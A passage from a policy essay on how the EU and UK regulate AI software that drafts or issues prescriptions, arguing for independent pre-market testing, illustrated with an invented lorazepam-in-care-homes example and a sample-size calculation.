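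Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision, except in some uses of biometric identification. A doctor who supervises 2,000 renewals a month and can stop the service might therefore satisfy it. Other EU laws are more restrictive. Medicines law defines a prescription as something a qualified professional issues, and data protection law limits fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, particularly if they use health data.

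The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in medical devices were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 August 2028. The Commission proposal that would loosen Rule 11 would also stop most of these duties from applying directly to medical devices and rely on device law instead. Since 2 August 2026, a simpler duty has required systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI. For at least the next year and a half, European patients will be protected mainly by the device rules and by the doctor who signs the prescription.

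### The United Kingdom in 2026

In Britain, which has no AI Act, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates prescribing software under device regulations from 2002, which derive from older European law. These regulations put many decision-support products in class I, which lets manufacturers certify their own products. The MHRA has planned for years to move riskier software into higher classes. In September 2025 it set up a national commission, which is due to recommend a new framework for AI in health care in 2026. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

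Two other requirements partly fill the gap. Under NHS standards, both the software's maker and the organisation that installs it must identify and record hazards, and have a qualified clinician take charge of the assessment. The Human Medicines Regulations allow only listed professionals, such as doctors and suitably qualified nurses and pharmacists, to prescribe a prescription-only medicine. Software can therefore draft a lorazepam prescription for the invented patient in an English care home, but one of these professionals must issue it.

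Britain has strict rules about who can sign a prescription but fairly relaxed ones about the software that drafts it. Reviewers often miss errors in a draft, so its quality deserves more attention than it gets under class I, the lowest-risk category of medical device.

### Lighter rules or approval before use

The case for lighter rules is strongest for simple tools. Hospitals have used drug interaction databases for decades, and the main fault of these databases is that they show too many warnings, which prior approval wouldn't fix. If every change to a drug rule needed a regulator's permission, software would keep recommending outdated practice until the change was approved. A long approval process also favours large companies and doesn't help patients who currently have no doctor.

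The argument is weaker for software that acts alone, because injuries are a slow way to discover a fault. Take the invented figures from the discussion of liability, in which lorazepam raises the monthly rate of hip fractures from 2 to 3 per 1,000 residents. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a regulator would need about:

7.84 × (0.002 + 0.003) ÷ 0.001² = 39,200 resident-months

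in each group, or roughly 3,300 residents followed for a year with the software and as many without it. By then the software would have caused about 39 extra fractures. In practice it would probably cause more, since care homes don't report every fall to a software company and a fall in someone with dementia surprises nobody.

Clinicians reviewing samples of orders would notice lorazepam prescribed with oxycodone much sooner than anyone counting fractures. But a tester could find the same fault in an afternoon, before launch, by running the software on a hundred invented patients who take opioids. Because the hazard is already known, there is no good reason to leave the fault to be found when the software is used on real residents.

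Approval has limits too. A trial before launch would need as many residents as monitoring after launch to detect the same rise in fractures, so few companies would run one. Approval also covers only the version the regulator saw, and a supplier may replace the underlying model a month later. Regulators would need to require the safety tests again after each important change and have the power to stop the service if it failed them.

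Regulators could reasonably let companies sell interaction alerts and sedation scores without approval, provided the software shows its sources. Language models that draft orders should pass independent tests before sale, even if a doctor signs the orders, because the signature is a weaker check than the American criteria assume. Software that orders drugs alone should need approval for each group of drugs, starting with those where a mistake shows up in a blood test and a doctor can correct it in time. Sedatives for people with dementia should be the last group approved, if they are approved at all.
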